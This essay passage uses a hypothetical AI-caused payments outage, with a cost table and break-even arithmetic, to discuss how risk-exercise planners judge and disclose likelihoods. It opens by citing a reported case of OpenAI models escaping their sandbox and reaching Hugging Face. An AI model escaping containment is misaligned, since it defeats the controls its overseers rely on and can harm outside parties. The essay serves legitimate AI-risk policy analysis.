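What people knew when they made a likelihood judgment is better evidence of its quality than the outcome. According to OpenAI's own report, cited in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), staff saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. After that, a low estimate would have been hard to defend even if the models had never reached Hugging Face.

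### Three days without card payments

An imaginary company processes card payments for most of a country's shops and lets an AI agent maintain its software. One night the agent installs a faulty update that corrupts the account records. Planners want to run an exercise on this failure and consider three versions.

| Length of outage | What has to go wrong | Total loss | Break-even chance per year |
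|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | The update corrupts the main records, and staff restore them from a copy | $300 million | 27% |
| 3 days | It also corrupts the standby copy, and staff rebuild the records from older ones | $8 billion | 1% |
| 3 weeks | No usable copy survives anywhere | $90 billion | 0.09% |

The last column covers a precaution, a separate system that can carry half the payments and costs $40 million a year. It would halve the loss, saving $4 billion in the three-day outage, so by the break-even formula it pays for itself if the chance of such an outage is above 1% a year.

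The planners choose three days. They describe the exercise as neutral about probability, and nobody in the room has mentioned a number. But to get to three days they have probably made most of these judgments:

- An agent is likely enough to make such a mistake to deserve one of the year's few exercises, which could have gone to a fire or a strike.
- The mistake could plausibly reach the standby copy, or they would have stopped at six hours.
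- It is very unlikely to reach every older copy as well, or they would have gone on to three weeks.
- Rival companies that use the same AI model won't suffer the same fault that week, so shops can switch some payments to them.
- It won't happen in the week before Christmas.
- Next year's agent won't have much more access to the records than this year's.

Some of these choices could have other explanations. The planners might leave out Christmas because they want a typical week to compare with last year's exercise. They might choose three days because the company's cash would run out on the fourth, in which case likelihood had little to do with the choice. The flood fund's test helps distinguish these explanations. If the planners would switch to three weeks after an engineer told them that one bad update in five would destroy every copy, they had stopped at three days because they thought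 a longer outage too unlikely.

Leaving out the three-week outage can change what the company does. Suppose at most one of these outages happens in a year, and the planners privately guess the chances are 5% for a six-hour outage, 0.5% for a three-day outage and 0.05% for a three-week outage. In an exercise on the three-day outage alone, the precaution looks like a waste of money, because 0.5% is below the break-even chance of 1%.

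With all three included, the average loss is

$$0.05 \times \$0.3\text{bn} + 0.005 \times \$8\text{bn} + 0.0005 \times \$90\text{bn} = \$100\text{ million a year}$$

and halving it saves $50 million, more than the precaution costs. Without the three-week outage, the saving would be only $27.5 million. The decision therefore depends on the version that the planners rejected as too far-fetched, even though they themselves think it has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year.

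A planner who distrusts the figure of 1 in 2,000 can instead ask how likely the three-week outage would have to be to justify the precaution, as defenders of deep uncertainty would advise. Given the other two guesses, the precaution is worth taking if the annual probability of the outage is above about 1 in 3,600. The planners may find it easier to argue about whether the probability is above or below that threshold.

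### What an exercise could disclose

The company could show outsiders these judgments by publishing an extra half page with its results. There it would explain that the planners stopped at three days because staff had rebuilt the records that quickly in drills, and because the planners thought the loss of every copy was much less likely. It would name the worse cases they rejected, such as the three-week outage and a fault that hits several payment companies at once. It would also give a rough range for the yearly chance of the three-week outage, say 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, and list the losses for all three outage lengths.

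That range runs from well below the break-even chance of 1 in 3,600 to well above it. A shopkeeper or regulator who reads the half page can see that whether the precaution is worth its price depends mostly on how safe the older copies are. They could then ask someone to check the copies, which might cost less than the precaution.

Results at several severities are the easiest of these to defend because they need no probability, and readers can apply their own. The analysts have more work to do, since they must work out three disasters instead of one, and they still have to choose the worst disaster on the list and have a reason for stopping there.

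For AI, the note also needs a date and some idea of when it will stop being true. Similarly, when OpenAI accepts the risk of a model, it documents its reasons, including the foreseeable conditions under which they "may no longer hold". The payments company could commit to revising its range whenever it installs a new model or gives the agent access to another copy of the records.

Stating likelihoods as numbers has drawbacks. A range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 looks calculated, when it may have come from an informal discussion among four people. Newspapers will quote whichever end makes the better headline. A firm can reduce the false precision by saying where the range came from and by using broad bands such as "less likely than 1 in 500". But broad bands may be too wide to help with the decision, as this one would be.

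People will also dispute the probabilities, and some will have money at stake. A company that doesn't want to pay for a precaution can argue for a probability below the break-even chance. Leaving out the probability doesn't prevent such disputes. The Federal Reserve's scenario has no stated probability, but American banks still lobbied hard over its severity, arguing about share prices and bond yields.

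Lawyers may object more strongly than analysts. Under a law that covers "foreseeable" risks, a written estimate is proof that the company foresaw the risk. If the outage happens, a claimant can cite the "1 in 500" estimate and ask why the company didn't spend the $40 million. A cautious lawyer would prefer the word "remote", or no written estimate at all. This is a poor reason to leave the public uninformed, but it will influence what companies write unless the law gives them some credit for candour.

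Some details are also dangerous to publish, because a note explaining exactly which worse attack the planners left out, and why the defences would fail, would help an attacker. American nuclear regulators keep their design basis threat secret for this reason. An AI developer could give the full version to a regulator and publish a summary. California already has a channel for reporting to the state. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The breach at Hugging Face started with that kind of internal use.
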